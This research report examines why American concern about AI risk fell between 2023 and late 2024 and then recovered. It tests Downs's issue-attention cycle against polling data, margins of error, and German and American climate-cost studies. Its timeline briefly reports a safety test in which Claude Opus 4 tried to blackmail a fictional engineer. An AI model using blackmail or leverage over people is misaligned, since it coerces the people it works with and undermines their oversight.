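# Cost realization, fatigue or displacement: testing why attention to AI risk declines

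## The issue-attention cycle and the three explanations

Public attention to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), which range from lost jobs to systems that escape human control, peaked in 2023. Several measures of public concern then fell, but rose again in 2025 and 2026. Attention to other issues, especially the environment, has fallen in similar ways, and three explanations recur. People may lose interest when they realize what solving the problem would cost them, they may tire of the warnings, or another issue may draw their attention away.

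All three explanations appear in Anthony Downs's 1972 magazine article *Up and Down with Ecology*. Downs, an economist, tried to explain why Americans had suddenly become so interested in the quality of their environment, and how long their interest would last. Public attitudes had changed much faster than the environment itself. He concluded that public perception of most "crises" in American domestic life depends less on changes in real conditions than on a regular cycle of rising interest and growing boredom. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages, which he thought almost always come in the same order.

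### The five stages

In the pre-problem stage a bad condition already exists, and some experts or interest groups may be alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than when the public takes an interest. Downs thought this had been true of racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States.

Downs called the next stage alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, makes the public aware of the problem and frightened by it. People also become confident that society can do something effective about it fairly soon. Downs traced that confidence to an American habit of treating obstacles as external to the structure of society and believing that enough effort will remove them without fundamental social change.

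In the third stage, people slowly realize how much money progress would cost and what sacrifices it would require from large groups. They also learn that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit someone, often millions of people. Cars cause congestion and a good deal of smog, but they also let people get around, and Americans kept buying them. Downs's harsher example was housing, where most upper-middle-class whites valued living apart from poor people and Black people, so equal access to the suburbs meant taking away something they valued. He allowed that technology can sometimes remove a nuisance without requiring any sacrifice except money, but he thought Americans begin by expecting this in nearly every case.

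This stage passes almost imperceptibly into the fourth, a gradual decline of interest. As people realize how difficult a solution would be, and how costly to themselves, some get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the subject, and some get bored. Most people feel a mixture of these. By then, Downs added, "some other issue is usually entering Stage Two", and it attracts more public attention because it is newer.

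In the post-problem stage that follows, attention stays low for a long time, with occasional revivals. This stage differs from the first because the period of high interest leaves agencies and programs behind. The Office of Economic Opportunity, which the federal government set up early in the "War on Poverty" of the 1960s, was still running programs after poverty had faded as a central issue. Problems that have been through the cycle therefore get more attention on average than problems nobody has discovered yet, and public interest in them can return from time to time. A revival like that of 2025 and 2026 is thus consistent with the model. But Downs said little about what causes a revival, except that part of an old problem may become connected to a new one.

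Downs did not expect every problem to go through the whole cycle. The likely candidates hurt a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population, so most people are not reminded of them daily. They arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They are also not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. This last condition matters because, according to Simonpoli's (2023) student guide to the cycle, Downs believed that people consume news largely as entertainment, so a problem has to stay dramatic to hold their attention.

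### Three explanations in one account

*Cost realization* means that people lose interest in a problem because they come to see what solving it would cost them. *Fatigue* means that people respond less to each further warning or event because they have been exposed to earlier ones. *Displacement* means that an issue loses attention because a rival issue takes it.

Downs included all three explanations but combined them into one sequence. In his fourth stage, people become bored as they realize the costs. Fatigue in the sense just given does not require that realization, because people could tire of a problem even if the remedy were free. Downs also says that a rival issue arrives "by this time", when interest is already waning. His wording leaves open whether the new issue draws attention away from the old one, which would be displacement, or receives attention that the old one had already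 lost.

Downs's discouraged citizens are also hard to match to a single explanation. In a review of opinion research for the Public Agenda Foundation, Immerwahr (1999) found that Americans' concern about the environment had fallen, and attributed this to frustration over invisible, long-term problems such as global warming rather than to apathy. This fits Downs's account, but the frustration might come from the price of the remedies, which would point to cost realization, or from years of warnings with little visible result, which would point to fatigue.

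One of Downs's examples fits none of the three explanations. He wrote that interest in the problems behind the big-city riots dropped sharply once the riots stopped, or at least once the media covered them less. That drop could have happened without anyone realizing what a solution would cost, growing tired of the problems or turning to a new cause. The events ended, and attention faded as it does after most events. This report calls that pattern *ordinary decay*. Each of the three explanations has to account for a decline in attention better than ordinary decay does.

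### Attention, concern, salience and policy support

People who write that the public "lost interest" in something may mean any of four things, and each has its own kind of data.

*Attention* is how much people and media engage with an issue. Researchers measure it by counting news articles, internet searches or social media posts. *Media coverage of sustainable development issues* (Holt and Barkemeyer, 2012), for example, tracked environmental topics in 112 newspapers around the world. Such counts can be weekly or daily. They record behaviour but don't show what people think about the issue, since a large number of articles could express alarm, admiration or boredom.

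*Concern* is how worried people say they are about an issue when they are given a named issue in a survey and asked to rate their worry on a scale. Respondents can say they are very worried about ten issues at once, so more worry about one need not mean less reported worry about another.

*Salience* is how high an issue ranks among all the issues on a person's mind. Good Authority, a political science site, points out that salience is relative because people have limited time and mental bandwidth. Surveys usually measure it with an open question that allows one answer: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Since 2023, a survey at Washington University in St. Louis has put a similar question to 10,492 people, without offering a list of topics. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* reports that the economy and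 inflation came first across time and party lines. Allowing only one answer builds some displacement into the measure, because a jump in prices will push other problems down the ranking even if nobody worries about them any less.

Few Americans had named global warming or the environment when asked for the most important problem, but Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, found more concern about both when they changed the question. Because wording alone can change the result, comparisons over time need a *same-wording series*, meaning repeated surveys that ask an identical question. Replacing "problem" with "issue" makes less difference. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, found the two sets of answers strikingly similar, with both mostly tracking how bad things looked in a given area at the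 time. An issue that people care about a great deal can therefore drop out of the answers when it seems under control.

*Policy support* is the share of people who favour a given remedy. Respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, say whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each of a list of problems that includes the environment. *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-1998* (Smith, 1999) reproduces the full wording, including a preamble stating that none of the problems can be solved "easily or inexpensively". Respondents are therefore reminded of cost, if only in general terms, just before they answer, unlike people who are asked a plain question about worry.

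American opinion on the environment shows how widely these measures can diverge. Some years after the surge that Downs wrote about, an article in *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reported that "pollution/ecology" had largely vanished from answers about the country's biggest problems. Support for spending more on environmental programs had also fallen slightly. But support for environmental protection in general had lasted, and the article concluded that it was not a passing product of media coverage. Another piece in *Resources* described the environment as having gone from a limited concern to a universal one, while most Americans had turned their attention elsewhere. An analyst who had only the most-important-problem answers would have wrongly reported that Americans had stopped caring.

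### How well the cycle has held up

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, observed that Downs based his model on his impression of the ecology issue, not on any measurement. They looked for the cycle in the structure of the US government. From the *United States Government Manual*, they coded 2,071 organizational changes between March 1933 and July 1982 and sorted them by policy area and decade. Each change was the founding of an organization, its abolition, or its replacement by a successor. They reasoned that a government that takes an interest in a problem often creates or reorganizes an office to deal with it, and that doing so takes an explicit decision, whereas a budget can grow through inertia.

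Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Sixty-seven percent of all the changes in environmental organizations came in the 1970s, and 61 percent of those in defense came in the 1940s. Changes in natural resources were spread most evenly, with 29 percent in the 1970s, the busiest decade, and 26 percent in the 1930s. Changes in agriculture and commerce peaked under the New Deal, those in welfare and transportation in the 1960s, and those in health, energy and justice in the 1970s.

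Peters and Hogwood also backed Downs's claim that a problem keeps more attention after its peak than it had before. In five areas, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. That figure deserves some caution because their "1930s" cover less than seven years and their "1970s" more than twelve, which tilts the comparison towards later activity. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s and is not among the five, had about as many changes per decade after its peak as before it.

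They then compared the government's record with the public's. Gallup had asked its most-important-problem question in 79 polls between 1935 and 1981, and twelve of the policy areas appeared in the answers. Public salience and organizational activity peaked in the same decade in seven of the twelve. Organizational activity peaked a decade later in four, and it peaked first only in welfare. This is decent evidence that government offices follow public opinion, but it doesn't explain why opinion moved. Data grouped by decade are also too coarse to reveal much about a case like AI risk, where attention rose, fell and recovered within a few years.

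A *share measure*, which expresses attention as a fraction of a total, can fall while the raw count rises. In the same tables, changes in natural resources organizations rose from 24 in the 1960s to 32 in the 1970s, but fell from 7 to 6 percent of all organizational changes because the total across the government grew faster.

Michael Howlett, however, found little support for the cycle in Canadian data on nuclear energy and acid rain from 1977 to 1992. Soroka (1999), in *Policy Agenda-Setting Theory Revisited*, replied that Howlett's work had major flaws in its data, its statistics and its reading of the theories, and that the theories had empirical problems of their own. In the newspapers that Holt and Barkemeyer followed, coverage of climate change went through a series of cycles, but coverage of sustainable development rose in steps and did not fall back to its old level, although Downs's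 model implies that it should.

In a 2015 retrospective on Downs's article, Gupta and Jenkins-Smith discussed broader complaints that the cycle has too many stages, neglects how new institutions can sustain attention, and ignores links between issues. The complaint about institutions seems a little unfair to Downs, since agencies persist in his fifth stage. The complaint about links is more serious, because if a second issue can raise attention to the first as well as suppress it, the arrival of a big new story does not by itself establish displacement.

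Peters and Hogwood also doubted that public attention to wars, such as the Second World War, or to energy crises would follow the cycle as Downs described it, because outside events keep renewing that attention. Downs himself wavered on how much the cycle covers. He wrote of "most key domestic problems" in one place and conceded in another that not all major problems go through it.

Two gaps in Downs's model matter most for explaining a particular decline. Downs didn't specify how long the stages last. He wrote only that they "may vary in duration" from issue to issue, so a fall after six months fits the cycle as well as a fall after ten years, and almost any rise and fall in attention will look like a confirmation. He also didn't specify how much costs, boredom and a rival issue each contribute to the fourth stage, where all three operate. Even the timing of the third stage is uncertain.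 Peters and Hogwood could not tell whether Downs meant that people realize the costs before or after the government acts, and they noted that costs often become apparent only once officials try to carry out a new law.

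## How attention to AI risk and concern about it moved, 2023 to 2026

Almost any rise and fall can look like Downs's cycle, so an explanation of the AI case has to start with what fell, by how much and when. Concern is better documented than attention. On 3 April 2023 the polling firm YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. On the same question, the share was 36 percent in December 2024 and 45 percent in April 2026. Answers to other questions about AI followed different paths, and on one they hardly changed after 2023. None of these questions measures attention.

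### The extinction question

YouGov (2023) repeated the question on 20 November 2023 and found that 43 percent were concerned. The share reached its low point of 36 percent in the firm's late 2024 survey, as reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. It was 37 percent in March 2025 (YouGov, 2025), 43 percent in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and 45 percent in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

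| Dates | Respondents (US) | Very or somewhat concerned | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | about 1 |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% | about 3 |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% | about 3 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% | about 4 |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% | 4 |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% | about 4 |
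| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% | 3.8 |

The margins for 3 April 2023, November 2023 and December 2024 are estimates that assume the firm weighted those polls much as it did in March 2025.

Even in April 2023, when 46 percent were concerned about AI, other threats worried more people. YouGov's second poll that month asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, and AI ranked fifth. Sixty-six percent were concerned about nuclear weapons, the same share about world war, 53 percent about a pandemic and 52 percent about climate change.

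In September 2026, 61 percent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 percent in 2023, while concern among conservatives had barely changed, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. This suggests that the national figure was above the spring's 45 percent, but it can't be calculated because there are no September figures for the rest of the public.

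### Which changes exceed sampling error

A poll of 1,100 people can miss the true figure by several points through the luck of who happens to answer. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(D × 0.25 ÷ n)

where n is the number of respondents and 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion splits evenly, which is the worst case. D is the design effect, a penalty for weighting. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample resemble the population, and the more unequal the weights, the less information a given number of respondents provides. In March 2025 YouGov's weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.921, so D was about 1 + 0.921², or 1.85. With 1,132 respondents, that gives a margin of 4.0 points. Without weighting it would have been 2.9.

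The difference between two polls is less certain than either poll's result, because each poll has its own sampling error. Its margin of error is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. Two polls with margins of 4 points therefore have to differ by more than 5.7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

| Comparison | Change (points) | Margin of the difference | Larger than the margin? |
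|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 to November 2023 | −3 | 3.1 | No |
| November 2023 to December 2024 | −7 | 5.0 | Yes |
| 3 April 2023 to December 2024 | −10 | 4.1 | Yes |
| December 2024 to March 2025 | +1 | 5.7 | No |
| March 2025 to June 2025 | +6 | 5.7 | Only just |
| June 2025 to April 2026 | +2 | 5.5 | No |
| March 2025 to April 2026 | +8 | 5.5 | Yes |
| 3 April 2023 to April 2026 | −1 | 3.9 | No |

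The 10-point fall is more than twice its margin of error, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation. The evidence for the rise between March and June 2025 is much weaker. The firm publishes whole percentages, so a reported gap of 6 points could be anything from 5 to 7. Seven polls also make 21 possible pairs, so a search for a notable jump will sometimes find one that arose by chance.

The recovery also appears when the polls are combined in pairs, so it doesn't depend on that one comparison. The polls of December 2024 and March 2025 agree closely and together show concern at about 36.5 percent, with a margin of error of just under 3 points. The polls of June 2025 and April 2026 average 44 percent, with a similar margin. The difference is 7.5 points, with a margin of about 4. By April 2026, concern was statistically indistinguishable from its level three years earlier.

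Concern may have begun to fall earlier than the totals suggest. Between April and November 2023, the share who were concerned dropped by only 3 points, but the share who were not very or not at all concerned grew from 40 to 47 percent. Rounding could account for a point or two of that increase, but the rest would still exceed the margin of error. Some Americans seem to have concluded in that period that AI would not end the human race. The unconcerned share was 49 percent in March 2025 and fell to 38 percent by April 2026.

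### How comparable the polls are

The formula covers only the error from random selection, and YouGov doesn't select at random from the whole population. It uses an *opt-in panel*, whose members volunteered to take surveys. The firm picks respondents to resemble American adults, then weights them by age, race, education, past vote and other traits. A *probability panel* starts with a random draw, usually of home addresses, and only people in the draw can join.

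Probability panels and opt-in panels report similar margins of error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), which surveyed 1,330 adults from a probability panel, has a margin of 3.5 points. But the margin for an opt-in poll depends on the extra assumption that weighting has removed every relevant difference between volunteers and everyone else. If volunteers are always a little more worried about technology than other people, that bias cancels out when polls from the same panel are compared, but a bias that changes over time does not. A probability panel that had asked the extinction question since 2023 would settle whether a changing bias explains the fall in concern. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) shows that the center's panel has repeated its core AI questions, but both waves date from 2026, too late to capture the fall.

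Some changes in how the polls were conducted seem to have had little effect on the results. The polls of 3 April and 20 November 2023 covered all adults, while most of the later ones covered adult citizens. Non-citizens make up less than a tenth of American adults, so even a 30-point gap between them and citizens would shift the total by under 3 points. The firm also updated its political weighting, from 33 percent Democrats and 28 percent Republicans in April 2023 to 31 percent Democrats and 32 percent Republicans in March 2025. The two parties differed by only 3 points on the extinction question in 2025, so the new weighting can hardly have affected the total.

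Question order was a more reasonable worry. In the first April poll, respondents had just answered a question about a proposed pause in AI development, which quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Some people on social media objected that this could push answers towards alarm, and YouGov ran the second poll partly in response. This time YouGov asked about human extinction in general first, listed AI among nine possible causes, let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and moved the pause question later. Concern was again 46 percent.

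Answers to the pause question were less consistent. The first poll found 69 percent support for a six-month pause. About a week later, the second poll put the same wording to a third of its respondents and found 61 percent support. The margin of error for a group that small is about 5 points, so chance is not a good explanation for the 8-point gap. Earlier questions may have affected the answers, or news of the open letter that prompted the question may have begun to fade. In either case, using identical wording was not enough to ensure a fair comparison.

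Changing a question's wording makes polls even harder to compare. In early 2026 YouGov asked about the danger that "a technology", rather than AI, would end the human race, and *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* puts concern at 41 percent. AI is a technology, so this share should be at least as high as the share worried about AI, but it was slightly lower than the 45 percent recorded for AI that spring. The gap is within sampling error, but a similar oddity appeared in April 2023, when 43 percent were concerned about human extinction from any cause and 66 percent about extinction by nuclear weapons. Naming a specific cause seems to make people worry more, so adding the 41 percent to the series on AI would create a false dip.

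### Other questions about AI

Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans whether AI does more harm than good. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40 percent thought so in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. Even with a margin of error of 4 points on each survey, both changes would be too large to be due to chance. These results are the best independent support for a real fall and recovery, because a different organization found the same pattern with a different question. However, the question doesn't quite measure worry, because respondents could also answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, as 52 percent did in 2026. Someone who found a chatbot useful in 2024 might have moved from "more harm" to "equal" without becoming less afraid of what AI could become.

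A second YouGov question gives stronger evidence than the extinction question that concern rose in 2025. The share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 40 percent in March 2025 and 47 percent in June, a gain well outside sampling error. The share was 46 percent in the spring of 2026, so on this measure most of the recovery happened in the first half of 2025.

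The Pew Research Center's figures show no fall to recover from. Its surveys ask whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned:

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
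| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) had 3,488 respondents in June 2026 and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. If the earlier surveys were about as precise, two results would have to differ by more than 2.5 points for the difference to exceed sampling error, and no change after 2023 is that large. The 2021 survey described AI in different words, and the panel added some telephone interviews after June 2024, but neither change affects the main pattern of a large jump followed by a plateau.

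Both results can be right, because the Pew Research Center asked which of two feelings was stronger. A person who was terrified in 2023 and only uneasy in 2025 would have given the same answer both times, and so would a person who stopped fearing extinction but started worrying about work. Americans became less worried about extinction for a while, and less likely to think AI does net harm, but there is no sign that they became more comfortable with AI in their daily lives. The opt-in polls may also overstate how far concern about extinction fell. Among adults under 30, it dropped from 60 percent in April 2023 to 27 percent in March 2025, but careless answers from young respondents are a known weakness of opt-in panels.

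Worry about jobs did not fall either. YouGov found that the share of workers concerned that AI would cost them their job, hours or pay was 35 percent in both July 2023 and March 2024, 34 percent in August 2024 and 35 percent in June 2025. Predictions about the labor market as a whole then became more pessimistic. In Gallup's surveys, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 73 percent in 2025 to 79 percent in 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked a different question, about job opportunities, and found a larger increase in the share expecting a decrease, from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026.

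Worry about jobs did not fall along with worry about extinction. If people were simply tired of hearing about AI, one might expect both to have fallen, so this difference makes any general explanation of the decline harder to support.

### A claimed fall from 67 to 36 percent

A much steeper decline is attributed to the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that works on public awareness of AI, with concern about losing control of AI falling from 67 percent to 36 percent. This would be good evidence if both figures came from asking the same population the same question on two dates, but that has not been established, and there are reasons to doubt it.

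A drop of 31 points would be three times as large as the national fall on the extinction question. Adults under 30 did move that far on it, but no national total in a same-wording series above has changed by nearly that much. Gaps of about that size appear between questions with different wording. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put concern about a threat to human survival at 73 percent, 28 points above the YouGov figure of that spring. Thirty-six percent was also the share worried about extinction in December 2024, so the claim may combine two unrelated surveys, though that is only a guess. Until someone matches the two questions and their dates, the claim should not count as evidence of a decline.

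### News coverage and searches

None of this shows that attention peaked in 2023. Only counts of articles, searches or posts could show that. The peak is an assumption in what follows, plausible because so many of the famous warnings came that year. The fall in concern, however, is supported by figures.

A useful count would have to separate articles about AI risk from other articles about AI. Articles that mention AI include product launches, earnings reports and advice on homework, and their number could rise while coverage of the dangers fell. Searching for a phrase such as "existential risk" avoids that problem, but writers may describe the same fear as "loss of control" or "rogue agents" a few years later, and the search would miss those articles. The set of outlets would also have to stay fixed, as it did in Holt and Barkemeyer's study of 112 newspapers.

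Search data need similar care. Google Trends, the usual source, reports searches for a term as a share of all searches in a place and period, not as a count, and rescales the results so that the highest point equals 100. A new record in 2026 would therefore lower the 2023 peak on the chart, even though search behaviour in 2023 had not changed.

Even for opinion on AI, long-run, comparable data is rare because most surveys capture a single moment (Our World in Data, *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*).

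Survey evidence suggests that people can be concerned about AI risk without treating it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI out of their top two. A single survey cannot show a trend, but this result makes the return of concern to its 2023 level poor evidence that AI was again prominent in people's minds.

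### The main shocks

These are the best-known events that could have raised attention to AI risk suddenly:

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model.
- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months.
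- **1 May 2023:** News broke that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google in order to speak freely about the dangers of AI.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies signed it.
- **1–2 November 2023:** The British government held the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
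- **17 November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within a week.
- **27 January 2025:** American technology shares fell sharply after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model.
- **22 May 2025:** Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a safety test.
- **28 May 2025:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in an interview that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.
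- **22 October 2025:** The Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.
- **Mid-September 2026:** AI industry figures issued a series of warnings, which YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* mentions as the week's news.

Choosing events by fame favours those that drew heavy coverage, so using the list to explain coverage would be partly circular. The gap between November 2023 and January 2025 may reflect forgotten events as well as a quiet year. A proper test would set a rule for choosing events before looking at their effects.

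The release of ChatGPT did not immediately alarm people. Pew Research Center surveyed people from 12 to 18 December 2022, two weeks after the release, and found 38 percent more concerned than excited about AI, about the same as a year earlier. By its survey of 31 July to 6 August 2023, the share had risen to 52 percent. Whatever raised concern happened between the two surveys, a period that included the release of GPT-4, Hinton's departure from Google and both open letters.

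YouGov's poll of 20 November 2023, three days after Altman's dismissal, found concern no higher than in April, although that week was one of the most heavily reported in the industry's history. DeepSeek's release doesn't seem to have made people more worried about extinction either, since only 37 percent were concerned five weeks after the fall in shares. Concern had risen by the end of June, after the blackmail disclosure and Amodei's warning, but the March and June polls are too far apart to show whether either event caused the rise.

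### The polls of September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 prompted new polling. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on 16 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same day, reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore (2026) wrote about a Politico poll in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. All three articles may concern the same survey. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

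These figures are high, but they come from questions that hadn't been asked before, so they can't show an increase. The 73 percent in the Quinnipiac University Poll isn't directly comparable with YouGov's 45 percent from April 2026, because the questions differ in ways that would produce a gap even if nobody had changed their mind. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which is easier to agree with than the prospect that AI will end the human race, which YouGov asked about. Only 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer, whereas 18 percent of YouGov's were unsure. Excluding the unsure raises YouGov's figure to 54 percent and closes over a quarter of the gap.

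The Quinnipiac University Poll repeated one question it had asked in March 2026, before the warnings. Fifty-three percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. A warning about rogue AI agents might well make people more afraid of extinction without changing their answer about day-to-day harm. The large rise among liberals on the older extinction question suggests that some people did become more afraid.

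## Cost realization

In April 2023 the best-known proposal for reducing AI risk was the six-month pause, and nobody had estimated its cost. By December 2024, when concern about extinction was lowest, California's legislature had passed an AI safety bill, the governor had vetoed it, and companies, investors and members of Congress had argued for months about the damage it would do. The cost realization hypothesis links these events by proposing that alarm required no sacrifice in 2023, and that some people gave it up when they saw what acting on it would involve.

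### How a price could reduce interest

Cost realization starts when someone turns a general wish, such as "AI should be safe," into a specific measure, such as a law that makes companies test their models before release. Until then, nobody can estimate the cost because nobody knows what the wish would require. Once a law is proposed, its opponents have good reason to estimate its cost and publicize it.

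People then find out who the remedy would hurt. It might be AI companies and their shareholders, workers who build data centers, users who would wait longer for better models, or the whole country if China took the lead. For someone who expects to be hurt, that belief is uncomfortable to hold alongside the belief that the problem is serious.

People who realize that a remedy requires sacrifices may stop supporting it but go on worrying, in which case policy support falls and concern doesn't. Or they may play down the problem, since an exaggerated danger doesn't call for sacrifices, and then concern falls too. Attention could fall in either case. But dropping the remedy can't by itself explain the 10-point fall on the extinction question, which is only about worry. For cost realization to explain that fall, people must have played down the problem, and most of the evidence for cost realization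 concerns people who dropped a remedy.

### Solution aversion

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, studied people who doubt a problem because they dislike the remedy. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes their climate experiment. Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then evaluated either regulation, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market remedy, such as green technology. Only 22 percent of Republicans who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55 percent of those who read about free-market remedies. The type of remedy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs about the temperature rise.

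Liberals did much the same on crime. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often violent home break-ins happen when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

These experiments are the clearest demonstrations that a remedy can change people's belief in the problem. But the samples were small, at 120 to 188 people per experiment. If about 40 Republicans read each version, the 33-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The Republicans were also reacting to regulation, which is not the same as expense. Green technology costs money too, so a high price alone might not have had this effect. Some participants may have used the temperature question to express disapproval of a tax they had just read about. That would not lower anyone's concern for months, which is what happened with AI.

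If solution aversion caused the fall in concern about AI, the fall should have been largest among people who object to regulation. Democrats and Republicans were only 3 points apart on the extinction question in 2025. A large effect of this kind is therefore unlikely, unless Republicans were more worried than Democrats to begin with.

### Germany's heating law

Germans went through most of the sequence in public in 2023. In late February the media reported on a leaked draft law requiring new heating systems to use at least 65 percent renewable energy from 2024. Three quarters of German homes had fossil-fuel heating. The cabinet approved the bill in April, and parliament passed a revised version with a 30 percent subsidy on 8 September. The debate centered on household costs and the government's authority to regulate heating, as Bechtel, Blossey and Michel recount in *Not in My Basement* (2026).

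Kramer's *Not in My Basement!* uses four waves of a survey that happened to follow the same panel of 8,335 people from directly before the debate until after it. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in opinion among people who faced unusually high costs with the change among everyone else, so anything that affected all Germans equally cancels out. Those who faced high costs became significantly less willing to pay for further climate policy and lost trust in the government, particularly if they had low or middle incomes. Neither their willingness to pay nor their trust recovered when the government backed down. *Exposure to Climate Policy Costs and Public Backlash* applies the same method to the same reform and finds that support for other climate policies did not change among those who faced high costs.

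This is strong evidence that visible costs make people less willing to pay, but it isn't evidence that they stopped worrying about the climate, because the reported effects concern money, trust and policy. The method would also miss a nationwide loss of interest, because it removes changes that everyone shares.

Costs seemed to worry people well beyond the households that faced them. In a survey of 2,377 Germans, Bechtel and colleagues found that a third were homeowners with fossil-fuel heating, but nearly half expected the law to affect them economically. Among voters of the far-right AfD, 37 percent owned such a system and 60 percent felt affected. Many people apparently did not distinguish the law from the earlier jump in energy prices. Kramer's comparison group must therefore have included people who also expected to pay, so the estimates probably understate the effect of expecting a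 cost.

National averages suggest a narrow backlash. On a seven-point scale, support for a ban on fossil boilers fell between November 2022 and September 2023, while support for most other measures held fairly steady, according to Agora Energiewende's *Die Zustimmung zu den meisten Maßnahmen der Energiewende blieb 2023 relativ konstant*. Such losses can be temporary. Support for phasing out coal fell by 10 points during the 2022 energy crisis but was back at its old level by 2024, according to RWI's *Sozialoekologisches Panel Auswertung der Befragungsergebnisse* (2025). Climate and environmental protection lost ground to other problems during the survey period, but Germans still named it most often when asked for the country's two most important problems.

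One experiment is evidence against cost realization. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Grossmann (2025), in *Public Support for Environmental Regulation*, gave property owners comprehensive information about the heating law's costs, requirements and timeline. The owners learned the facts, but neither their support for the law nor their heating plans changed significantly. If learning the costs reduces support, some effect should have appeared. A defender could answer that the owners had already made up their minds, or that accurate figures reassured some and alarmed others. Both answers are plausible, but if defenders can always add another, no result could count against cost realization.

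### Prices on carbon

Surveys about carbon taxes can vary the cost directly. The polling center AP-NORC (2025) asked Americans whether they would support a law imposing a carbon fee that would raise their household's monthly energy bills by a stated amount. It randomly assigned each person one of six amounts, so differences between the groups come from the price or from chance. It had asked the same question in three earlier surveys.

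| Monthly cost to the household | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 52% | 38% | 45% | 38% |
| $10 | 35% | 31% | 37% | 30% |
| $20 | 37% | 29% | 34% | 29% |
| $40 | 32% | 27% | 29% | 24% |
| $75 | 27% | 22% | 25% | 18% |
| $100 | 31% | 21% | 25% | 22% |
| *Average support* | 36% | 28% | 33% | 27% |
| *Share who say climate change is happening* | 75% | 74% | 78% | 73% |

Support fell as the household fee rose, but it was already surprisingly low at $1. In the same 2025 survey, 56 percent backed a tax on companies' carbon emissions, although companies would pass some of it on to customers. Support for a $1 household fee was 18 points lower, and it fell by only another 16 points between $1 and $100. The comparison is rough because the two questions differ in other ways, but it suggests that support depends at least as much on who appears to pay as on the amount.

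The gap between support for climate policy and willingness to pay for it has not closed. EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* (2026) reports that 62 percent of Americans want companies to pay a carbon tax. People were willing to pay an average of about $29 a month themselves, the lowest amount in a decade after adjusting for inflation.

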